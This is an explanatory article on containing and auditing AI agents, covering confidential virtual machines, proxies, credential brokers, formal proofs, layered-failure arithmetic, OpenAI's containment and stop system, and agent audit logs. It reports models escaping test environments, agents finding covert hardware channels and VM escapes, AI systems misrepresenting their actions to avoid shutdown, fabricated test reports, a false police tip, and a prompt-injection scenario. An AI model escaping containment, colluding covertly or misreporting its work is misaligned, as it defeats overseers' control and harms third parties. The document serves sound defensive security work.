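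A customer can check part of this through attestation. The firmware reports a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software each machine started with. It also confirms that the two machines belong together and that the agent's machine can share memory only with the other machine. The customer compares this report with the expected values. Attestation can reveal that the wrong software started, but not that an attacker compromised the right software after it started.

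The trusted part of Airlock is also fairly large. Going by the paper's line counts, the firmware and the Airlock machine contain about 9,500 lines of new code, and the machine also runs a full Linux kernel and NVIDIA's OpenShell software. The firmware changes are only 629 of those lines, few enough to review thoroughly. But the Airlock machine is far too large to meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to verify. The better argument for the design is that the agent can reach this code only through a few narrow channels.

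No commercial processor with Arm's version of this technology was available, so the researchers measured speed on a development board that imitates it in software. An OpenClaw agent attempted 12 tasks six times in each configuration.

| Average per task | One confidential machine | Airlock | Airlock with the outside ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds | 95.0 seconds |
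| Local processing only | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds | |

Airlock increased local processing time by a third but total time by only 7%, because the agent spent most of each task waiting for the model. Large transfers slowed down more, because the connection between the two machines carried 51% to 70% less data per second than a connection within one machine. The researchers expect the overhead to be smaller on real hardware. They didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct. They also didn't test resistance to attack, so the security claims rest on the analysis of the design.

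### Proxies, credential brokers and shared hardware

A proxy has to interpret requests that the agent writes. A perimeter assumes that all traffic passes through the proxy, that the proxy distinguishes operations as finely as the policy does, and that no request can take control of the proxy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) addresses the last assumption by requiring stronger isolation for software that a model's output could compromise, as well as for the code the model writes.

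According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a flaw in an intermediary that OpenAI had permitted its test environments to use defeated their isolation in July 2026, and models in those environments then broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI later reduced such connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. When the company set AI agents to attack its own environment, they found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. If a sandbox can contact a logging service that can contact the internet, that service belongs to the trusted computing base, even though a company might not think of it as part of the agent's perimeter.

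When an agent uses a credential broker, the perimeter depends on the broker attaching real credentials only to approved requests and on the receiving service not sending them back. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that a service might accidentally repeat a credential in its response. They suggest credentials that work only on one connection, or methods that prove possession of a key without sending it. If the broker fails, the agent may gain all the access that the broker's stored credentials permit, including those for other tasks. To check for leaks, a team can plant a harmless test credential in the broker and search for it in everything the agent receives.

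Two virtual machines on one processor share hardware even if they share no files or network. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's testing agents found a way to communicate through a shared processor. Airlock reduces the opportunities for such channels but doesn't eliminate them.

A hidden channel can combine two agents' permissions. Suppose one agent can read the sales ledger but can't send anything out, and another can send email but can't read the ledger. Neither can leak the ledger alone, but together they can if they exchange messages through the processor they share. An auditor won't find this channel in any permission record. To prevent this, a company could run the two agents on separate hardware. OpenAI instead added checks to its monitoring that look for models trying to collaborate.

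### Standard parts and custom parts

Anthropic found that the weakest components in its three agent products were the ones it had built itself. The hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux filter on requests to the kernel) were dependable, but Anthropic's network proxy failed. Well-funded attackers have been testing the standard components for much longer. Anthropic's engineers had expected their own components to be the weakest, and had concentrated their review of claude.ai on the newer parts. Outsiders also reported three flaws in Claude Code's start-up process, which acted on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project.

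This evidence covers a few failures at one company and dates from May. By October, OpenAI's testing agents had found previously unknown flaws in standard software, including ways out of virtual machines. They found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). According to OpenAI's account of the July incident, the intermediary was also a third party's product.

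Choosing standard components still makes sense, because a company's own sandbox would probably have more flaws than a well-known one. But a component's age and popularity no longer justify much confidence against an agent that can find new flaws. It also matters whether attackers have tested the component as a security boundary. A program that stores software packages, for example, may be old and popular but never have been tested that way.

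| Component | Trusted computing base | What the perimeter assumes | What the agent may gain if this fails | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Host's kernel, sandbox rules, part of the harness | The rules apply to every process | The user's account, or the whole machine | Attempt forbidden operations and confirm that updates are current |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor, container software, host's kernel | No request gets past both gVisor and the kernel | The host and other containers | Try to reach a second test container and follow published flaws |
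| Virtual machine | Hypervisor, virtual devices, processor | The guest can affect the host only through approved devices | The host, its credentials and other virtual machines | Attack from inside with full control of the guest |
| Confidential virtual machine | Processor, firmware, software in the machine | The host can't read or alter its memory | Any policies and credentials in the machine | Compare the attestation report with expected values |
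| Proxy | The proxy, its rules and the system it runs on | All traffic passes through it, and it understands each request | Other destinations, or other functions of approved ones | Send forbidden requests to approved destinations |
| Credential broker | The broker, its store of secrets and its rules | Real credentials go only into approved requests and never come back | Everything the stored credentials permit | Plant a test credential and search for it |
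| Shared hardware | Processor and firmware | Programs can't exchange information through it | Other programs' data, or the grants of another agent | Test for hidden channels or use separate machines |

### What a proof can establish

None of these checks can show that a kernel has no flaws, but a mathematical proof can come much closer if the kernel is small enough. Zhao and colleagues cite seL4, a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of code, as evidence that isolation and access control can be rigorously proved.

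seL4's developers completed their main proof in 2009. It shows that the kernel's C code behaves as a formal specification requires on every possible input. This rules out whole classes of error, such as writing outside the intended area of memory. Later proofs cover security. They show that if the system starts in a suitable configuration, a program can change only what its capabilities allow, and that the kernel prevents certain unwanted flows of information.

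The seL4 proofs assume that the processor behaves as the mathematical model describes, and that the start-up code and a small amount of low-level code are correct. The original proof also assumed a correct compiler, though later work removed that assumption for some processors. The proofs don't cover timing leaks or the programs that run on the kernel, so a proxy running on seL4 can still be faulty.

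For a perimeter, such a proof replaces the assumption that the kernel is correct with narrower assumptions about hardware, start-up and configuration. It hasn't been a realistic option for most organisations because it takes so much expert work. Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, according to its developers.

Language models could reduce the effort this takes by writing the proofs. A computer can check each step, so nobody would have to trust the model's reasoning. If proofs became easy enough to produce, they could cover small custom components, such as the network proxy that failed at Anthropic.

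But a proof covers only the property it states. A proxy that provably never crashes with a memory error could still allow an upload that its owner meant to block. Someone has to write down what the proxy should refuse before a model can prove that it does. The failure in Cowork happened because nobody had recognised that requirement.

### Layers that fail together

Since no layer is certain to hold, designers use several. Suppose that each of two layers has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and that either one would stop the agent by itself. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

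$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

Now suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared cause that defeats both layers at once, such as a flaw in a kernel they both depend on. Let $c$ be the chance of the shared cause, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the chances that each layer fails for its own reasons. Then

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}] = c + (1-c)\,p_1 p_2 = 0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0011,$$

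or about 1 in 900. The shared cause is ten times rarer than a failure of either layer, but it makes a complete failure eleven times more likely. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such rates for real agents.

The same calculation shows which improvements would help.

| Illustrative arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Two independent layers | 1 in 10,000 |
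| Two layers with a shared cause of 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 900 |
| Three layers with the same shared cause | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two layers with a shared cause of 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 5,000 |

Adding a third layer helps very little if the same cause can defeat all three. Making that cause ten times rarer helps much more, even though it makes neither of the original layers stronger.

Layers in the designs above often share a cause of failure. An operating-system sandbox and an ordinary container on the same computer both depend on its kernel. Two virtual machines may depend on the same hypervisor and processor. Two network filters may load their rules from the same file, and one typo there can disable both. The misconfiguration in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations had serious consequences partly because there was no second layer.

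The attacker can also cause several layers to fail together, because the skill that lets an agent defeat one layer may help it defeat the next. A capable agent doesn't encounter flaws at random, and it may keep trying. A failure rate such as 1 in 100, even if carefully measured, would therefore apply only to a particular agent making a particular number of attempts.

A team can find the dependencies two layers share by listing everything each layer needs to work, including configuration files, administrator accounts and update services, and looking for items on both lists. Testing each layer separately can't reveal these shared dependencies. The team can also switch one layer off in a disposable environment and check that the other still blocks the forbidden operation, because two controls may appear to guard the same route when only one does.

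The multiplication also applies only to harms that both layers can stop. A file restriction and a network filter both protect a secret from theft, because a thief has to read it and send it out, but only the file restriction protects it from deletion.

### OpenAI's containment rules

OpenAI changed its research environment in stages after the July incident. In August, it required that compromising one workload or supporting service must not be enough to give a model unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that accounts keep even when they don't need them.

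The company's stated aim is a strict boundary around the resources that each agent may use, which has to hold even against sustained and sophisticated attempts to cross it, as IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports. This is close to the perimeter idea, and in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the company describes how it enforces the boundary during training:

- Frontier models train with no live internet access. They work in an offline copy of parts of the web.
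- Sandboxes restrict each model's privileges, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet.
- Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape the boundaries or contact agents that they should be isolated from.
- OpenAI monitors the models as well, because the July incident convinced it that sandboxing alone is not enough.

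The August rule addressed what could follow from a compromised component, but a component can also be misconfigured without being compromised. On 20 September, a misconfiguration gave a model in training limited internet access. OpenAI's safety case, its documented argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The company then added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

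The run also failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI has since introduced a central stopping system called Control Room. When a research job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model first checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If someone orders a stop, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request.

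Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put this check in the software that runs the models because the code for research jobs changes often and is written by many teams. That follows Anderson's advice to concentrate checking in one place. The 35-second delay comes from storing earlier authorisations to save time, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder warned about in 1975, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. The delay is still short compared with the time people took to act in September.

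OpenAI now uses large-scale attacks by its own models as part of the evidence in its safety cases. This is a sensible way to test assumptions about the layers, though it can't prove them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes fully rigorous safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

These rules apply to models in training, which may not have finished their safety training. As models move into ordinary use and gain broader access, OpenAI relies more on their alignment and on other controls. On a customer's laptop, Codex works by default in an operating-system sandbox that lets it read most of the disk. A customer who wants a limit that holds whatever the model does would have to add some of the missing layers, such as a virtual machine without the laptop's credentials and a network filter outside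 that machine.

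## Whether an agent can be audited like any other workload

A perimeter can fail after an update, and tests can miss a route, so an organisation also has to keep checking what access its agents hold and how they have used it. Companies already do this for conventional software. An audit of a payroll program that reads employee records and sends payments to a bank, for example, would normally cover eight things.

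| Element | What the auditor asks about the payroll program |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Is it on a complete list of the company's software? |
| Owner | Which person answers for it? |
| Identity | Does it have an account of its own? |
| Granted access | Which records can it read, and which payments can it send? |
| Evidence of controls | Can the company show that the limits work? |
| Logs | What did it do, when and for whom? |
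| Periodic review | Does anyone check that it still needs this access? |
| Revocation | Can the company withdraw the access quickly? |

All eight apply to agents too. But the payroll program runs for years, does the same job every month and rarely passes work to other programs. An agent may exist for ten minutes, start several other agents, and take different steps the next time it gets the same request.

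### The case for using existing controls

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an Internet-Draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), states that "Agents are workloads". Under the draft, each tool that an agent calls has to establish who is calling and what the caller may do, as it would for any other program. Kasselman and colleagues worry that developers are reinventing ways to do this and will end up with incompatible systems. They therefore combine existing standards instead of proposing a new protocol. These standards include OAuth 2.0, which lets a user delegate limited access, and SPIFFE, which gives each running program an identity that others can verify.

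The draft's six authors work for OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and four companies that sell identity or security products, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but government agencies have reached a similar one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, because agents run on ordinary software, hardware and networks. *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad access are decades-old problems that agents make worse.

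The six agencies don't think ordinary controls are enough, though. They warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents, and recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Silverlock is more critical and argues that agents fit neither the controls for long-lived service accounts nor those for employees. But Cloudflare's design also builds on OAuth, so the disagreement is mostly about how much to add to existing controls.

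### Where the official work stands

As of December 2026, most of this work is unfinished. The workload identity working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft. In September a successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, replaced it. Adoption means that the group will keep developing the text, which is not yet a standard.

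NIST has two relevant projects. The first began in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asked for comments on topics including auditing and non-repudiation, which means having proof of an action that the responsible party can't later deny (NIST, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of an Identiverse conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, still invites comments on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It has published a summary of the responses but has not yet drafted a project description.

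The second project will adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists planned versions for single agents and for groups of agents, but so far the project has released only an annotated outline for predictive AI. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

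The six-agency guidance is complete, and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. It is advice rather than requirements an auditor could certify against. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied it to a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

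### Inventory

A company can list its payroll program once and update the entry when it changes. A list of individual agent runs would be out of date within minutes. The company therefore needs a lasting entry for each agent service and each kind of task, and a way to link every run to one of these entries.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations keep a trusted registry of agents and periodically compare it with the agents actually running. This can reveal agents that nobody registered, as well as entries for agents that no longer exist but whose access may still be active. The agencies also recommend refusing access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in the registry, which makes the registry more reliable because agents must be registered to get access.

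This doesn't help when a developer starts an agent on a laptop under the developer's own login. Other systems identify only the developer. NIST staff acknowledge that local agents make a central registry hard to maintain. The organisation would have to find these agents another way, for example by searching its computers for agent software.

The inventory should also include tools. Anthropic points out that a company can inspect a locally installed tool and pin its version, but the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after approval. The inventory entry for a remote tool approved last year may therefore no longer describe what the tool does.

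### Owner and identity

A company can easily give an agent an owner, as it would any other workload, by naming someone. One person can be responsible for thousands of runs if they all use the same task template. But an agent's actions may involve several people: the owner of the service, the author of the template, the person who made the request and the owner of the data. The six agencies advise settling legal accountability and ownership of risk in written policy. They give the example of several agents that together approve an incorrect payment. Each agent makes only part of the decision, and the logs are in different places, so it is hard to establish which part failed. Naming an owner doesn't solve that problem, but it gives someone the job of investigating it.

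Identity is harder to audit, because many people give an agent their own password or start it under their own account. If Alice does this, the log shows that Alice deleted a file even if the agent did it. NIST staff explain that such sharing destroys accountability, and they want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, which must stay the same for as long as the agent exists. When the agent acts for a user, its access token names the agent and the user in separate fields. A service can then check the permissions of both, and an auditor can search for everything the agent did or everything that agents did for that user.

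If a company knows which version of its payroll software ran, it can usually run that version again on the same data and get the same result. But an agent may act differently on the same prompt, so an investigator who knows its exact version still has to find out what it read and did during the run in question.

### Access that passes from agent to agent

An auditor can read a payroll program's permissions from its account settings, but an agent's permissions may depend on the task, on the person who asked and, in Cloudflare's design, on what the agent has already read. The auditor needs to know which permissions applied when the agent acted, so the company has to keep old versions of its policies. Kasselman and colleagues leave the format of these policies to each company but require that they be versioned and open to review.

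Delegation can also hide who started a request. For example, if a manager asks an agent to prepare a payment, that agent might start a second agent to check the invoice, and the second might call a third agent at the supplier. If the last request carries only the third agent's identity, nobody can tell from it that the manager began the chain. OAuth Token Exchange can keep a nested list of the earlier participants, but according to Silverlock, existing standards handle one step of delegation better than many steps or several people.

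The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that every delegation have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. With these records, an auditor can check that no agent gave another more authority than it had itself. This kind of check is familiar, but when a chain of delegations crosses into another company, the auditor also needs that company's records.

### Evidence that the controls work

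For ordinary software, an auditor might pick 25 changes at random and ask for evidence that someone approved each one. The same method gives weaker evidence for agents, because people accept most permission prompts. NIST staff warn that if people approve requests by reflex, their approvals no longer establish who is accountable.

Kasselman and colleagues also require the server that issues access tokens to record the approval and tie it to a particular grant. They don't accept a click in the agent's own window as authorisation, because the agent could produce that evidence by itself. Their requirement doesn't stop a person from approving a request carelessly.

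Results from attempts to cross the boundary are better evidence, provided the company keeps them with the date and the versions it tested. Such attempts test the boundary rather than the agent, which the six agencies warn may behave differently during an evaluation.

### The record Cloudflare proposes

Ordinary application logs often don't show whether an agent read a record or deleted it, or on whose behalf. Silverlock proposes an Agent Activity Log, where entries can be added but not changed. The harness, the network filter, the broker that issues credentials and other components that enforce the agent's limits write the entries. A company would send these entries to the system it already uses to collect security records.

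Each entry identifies the task, the person or system that started it, the template and the agent now acting. It also records the operation, the resource, the scope requested, the scope granted, the decision, the component that enforced it and the result. In the reconciliation example, a planted instruction led the agent to try to attach account history to a support case. The entry for that attempt, with invented values, might look like this.

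```yaml
time: 2026-12-03T02:04:17Z
task_run: reconcile-8841
template: nightly-reconciliation, version 12
started_by: finance-scheduler
current_actor: reconciliation-agent
enforced_by: harness
operation: create
resource: processor support case
requested_scope: full account history
resolved_scope: none
permission_state: 2, after reading protected report
decision: deny
outcome: request not sent
related_events: trace-5f2c
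```

An auditor could answer several questions from this entry alone.

| Audit question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The reconciliation agent, in run 8841 |
| On whose behalf? | The finance team's scheduler |
| What did it attempt? | To send the full account history to the processor |
| Which permissions applied? | Version 12 of the template, as reduced after the report |
| Did the limit hold? | Yes, at the harness, for this attempt |

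The entry doesn't include the agent's owner, who should be listed in the registry. It also doesn't show whether the agent also tried a direct connection, which the network filter would log separately. To find out why the agent made the attempt, an investigator would follow the trace to the ledger the agent had just read and look for the planted text there. The processor's records could confirm that no support case arrived.

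These fields cover most of the minimum that Kasselman and colleagues set for audit records. They also require a record of any risk assessment that influenced the decision and of every later revocation, with its cause. Finally, they require logging that makes tampering detectable, which Silverlock treats as optional and leaves to the storage system.

### What the record misses

Silverlock acknowledges that the log covers only activity that passes through an enforcement point. The network filter may see that the agent contacted a site but not what it sent, especially if the traffic is encrypted. Logging can also fail, so a night's log with no deletions may mean that the agent deleted nothing or that the component that records deletions was down. Silverlock therefore says companies should state these gaps. A simple way to do so would be for each component to write an entry every minute, so that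 missing entries would show when logging had failed.

Sources disagree about how much to record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring prompts, tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. Silverlock argues that a useful log doesn't need every prompt and reply, and that they may contain private information about customers and staff. The agencies admit that full logs are huge and repetitive, which makes important events harder to find.

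Without the text that the agent read, an investigator may never learn why it acted. But a complete copy of that text would be a second store of the company's secrets. A company could keep the short log entries for years and the full text for a few months under tighter access, although it would then lose the explanation for anything it discovered after deleting the text.

### Why the agent's own account isn't evidence

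Asking the agent what it did would be easier, and many agents already finish with a summary that is often accurate. But Silverlock points out that an attacker can influence the summary through the same text that influenced the actions. In the reconciliation example, the planted instruction could also have told the agent to describe the attachment as a routine audit step.

The agent's account can be wrong even without an attacker. A model can generate a report of a test it never ran, and the six agencies also warn that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid shutdown or constraint. The payroll program also writes its own log, but its developers decided in advance what it would write, and text in an employee's record can't make it write something else.

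An agent's own report of its actions is still worth keeping as a lead. The agencies recommend comparing agents' reports with system logs and raising an alert when they differ. If an agent reports reading two files and the log shows 2,000, the discrepancy deserves attention, whether the cause is an attack, a mistake or a badly written summary.

This comparison works only if the agent can't edit the log. The agencies describe an update agent with broad permission to write files. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding every request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

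Even reading logs can be risky if another agent does it, because the logs may contain an attacker's text. Anthropic's staff faced a similar problem when they discussed a successful malicious prompt in the company's internal chat. Someone noticed that other agents read the same channel and might follow the instructions, so the staff added a distinctive marker to the discussion to help them detect if one did.

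### Reviewing unused and denied access

Companies typically review employees' access every few months. For short-lived agents, Silverlock proposes reviewing the task templates instead, using the log as evidence. If an agent has completed many runs without using a permission, the system suggests removing that permission. If a task keeps failing after the same denial, the system may suggest adding the permission, but only if the task's definition and the owner of the data support it. A person decides on each suggestion, and any approved change applies only to later tasks.

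Neither signal is conclusive. The reconciliation agent might go 200 nights without opening a support case and then need to open one on the night the processor sends a faulty report. Repeated denials may come from an attacker who keeps trying a forbidden action until it looks routine. Both possibilities are good reasons not to let the system change permissions automatically.

The method also misses permissions that the agent uses every night but should never have had, because it looks for unused or missing ones. Silverlock doesn't discuss this limitation. In an example from the six agencies, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and checks the permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises one of the agent's minor tools can then approve payments, and the audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent made every request.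 To catch this, the owner of the financial system has to ask whether the agent should be approving payments at all.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

When a company dismisses an employee, it ends the person's work and closes their accounts. A company retiring an agent likewise needs to both stop it and revoke its access, because doing one does not do the other.

Stopping an agent's process may leave its credentials valid. Another agent that received a token from it, or a thief who copied one, could then keep using that token. OpenAI's Control Room, for example, stops a model's output but wouldn't by itself cancel a token that another service already holds. A scheduler might also start a new run the next night.

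If the operator revokes a credential instead, the process keeps running. It can still change local files, use its other credentials and perhaps continue over a connection that is already open. A service may also remember an earlier decision to allow access. Suppose it checks for revocation only every $c$ minutes, but checks the expiry time on every request. The credential then stops working there no later than

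$$t_{\text{end}} = \min(t_{\text{expiry}},\ t_{\text{revoked}} + c).$$

If the credential has eight minutes left and $c$ is two minutes, access ends within two minutes. If the service never checks for revocation, access lasts the full eight minutes. A permanent key at such a service would keep working until someone replaced it.

Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation, since they soon expire. This works well for routine clean-up, but in an emergency a few minutes is a long time for a program that can copy a whole table in seconds. They therefore also describe signals that one service can send to others when access has ended, and they forbid the recipients to keep using cached access decisions.

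An agent's access is much easier to revoke when the agent and its user have separate identities. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic made the virtual machine's token revocable without affecting the user's login. If the agent used the user's password, cutting it off would also lock out the user, and a manager might hesitate to do that on suspicion alone.

### What current harnesses provide

Many harnesses don't keep the records that such an audit needs. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, April 2026) examined 70 public agent projects, 67 of them open source. The list of projects dates from 23 March.

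| Audit records | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| No log of security events | 40% |
| Basic text logs | 35% |
| Structured records of actions, actors and times | 20% |
| Records designed to reveal tampering | 5% |

Only the three or four projects in the last row would satisfy the Internet-Draft's requirement on tampering. Hu also found that 17% of the projects had no isolation and ran the agent's actions directly on the host with full privileges. Another 45% used separate processes, 31% used containers and 7% used WebAssembly, a format for running programs with tightly limited access.

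These figures describe software projects rather than companies, so a business that uses a harness without an audit log may still get records from its databases, cloud provider and network. The sample also gives a small hobby project the same weight as a product with millions of users, and Hu didn't try to find every eligible project. AI agents helped search the code, but people made the final judgements. When researchers rechecked 15 projects, 94% of the entries initially matched.

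Hu's figures on how often these features occur together are less reliable. The paper reports that 89% of projects combine container isolation with structured security policies, but also that only 31% use containers at all. The simple counts don't depend on that calculation, and they are enough to show that an auditor can't assume a harness keeps useful records.

### Isolation that hides the agent

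Strong isolation can make an audit harder. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs running on a computer for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't monitor the agent. Anthropic explained that the virtual machine used to contain the agent also blocked the security software from monitoring what happened inside. From the outside, all the agent's activity looked like one program.

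As a partial remedy, Anthropic lets administrators export event logs from Cowork. An investigator can use these to reconstruct a session, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A security team might not learn until the afternoon that an agent damaged a shared folder that morning.

An agent that took control of the virtual machine could disable any monitoring software inside it, so it is safer to record events at the boundary. A proxy outside the machine can log each connection, and the host can log each change to a shared folder. These logs don't cover what happens entirely inside the machine, which matters less for containing harm but may be needed to explain it.

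### Records that nobody reads

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a case that better logging alone would not have solved. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites. In one incident in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal. But the company did not find the tip for about two months, and Fortune reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

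Anthropic later worked out what the model had done, so some record of it must have existed, but that record protected nobody during those two months. An auditor who asked only whether the company kept logs would have got a satisfactory answer. The auditor would also have needed to ask who reads the logs, how soon, and which events raise an alert.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than anyone can monitor them, and recommend combining automated analysis with human review. For an agent that is supposed to work only on test sites, a sensible rule would raise an alert whenever it submits a form anywhere else. These alerts should be rare enough for a person to check each one.

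The delay also affects how long a company should keep its records. If the records had been deleted after 30 days, a search two months later would have found nothing. Revoking access couldn't have helped by then, because the police had already received the tip.

A company can have a test agent attempt something harmless but forbidden, without warning the people who monitor it, and time how long they take to respond. If nobody responds within a week, the log may still help an investigator, but the company shouldn't count it as a way to stop an agent.
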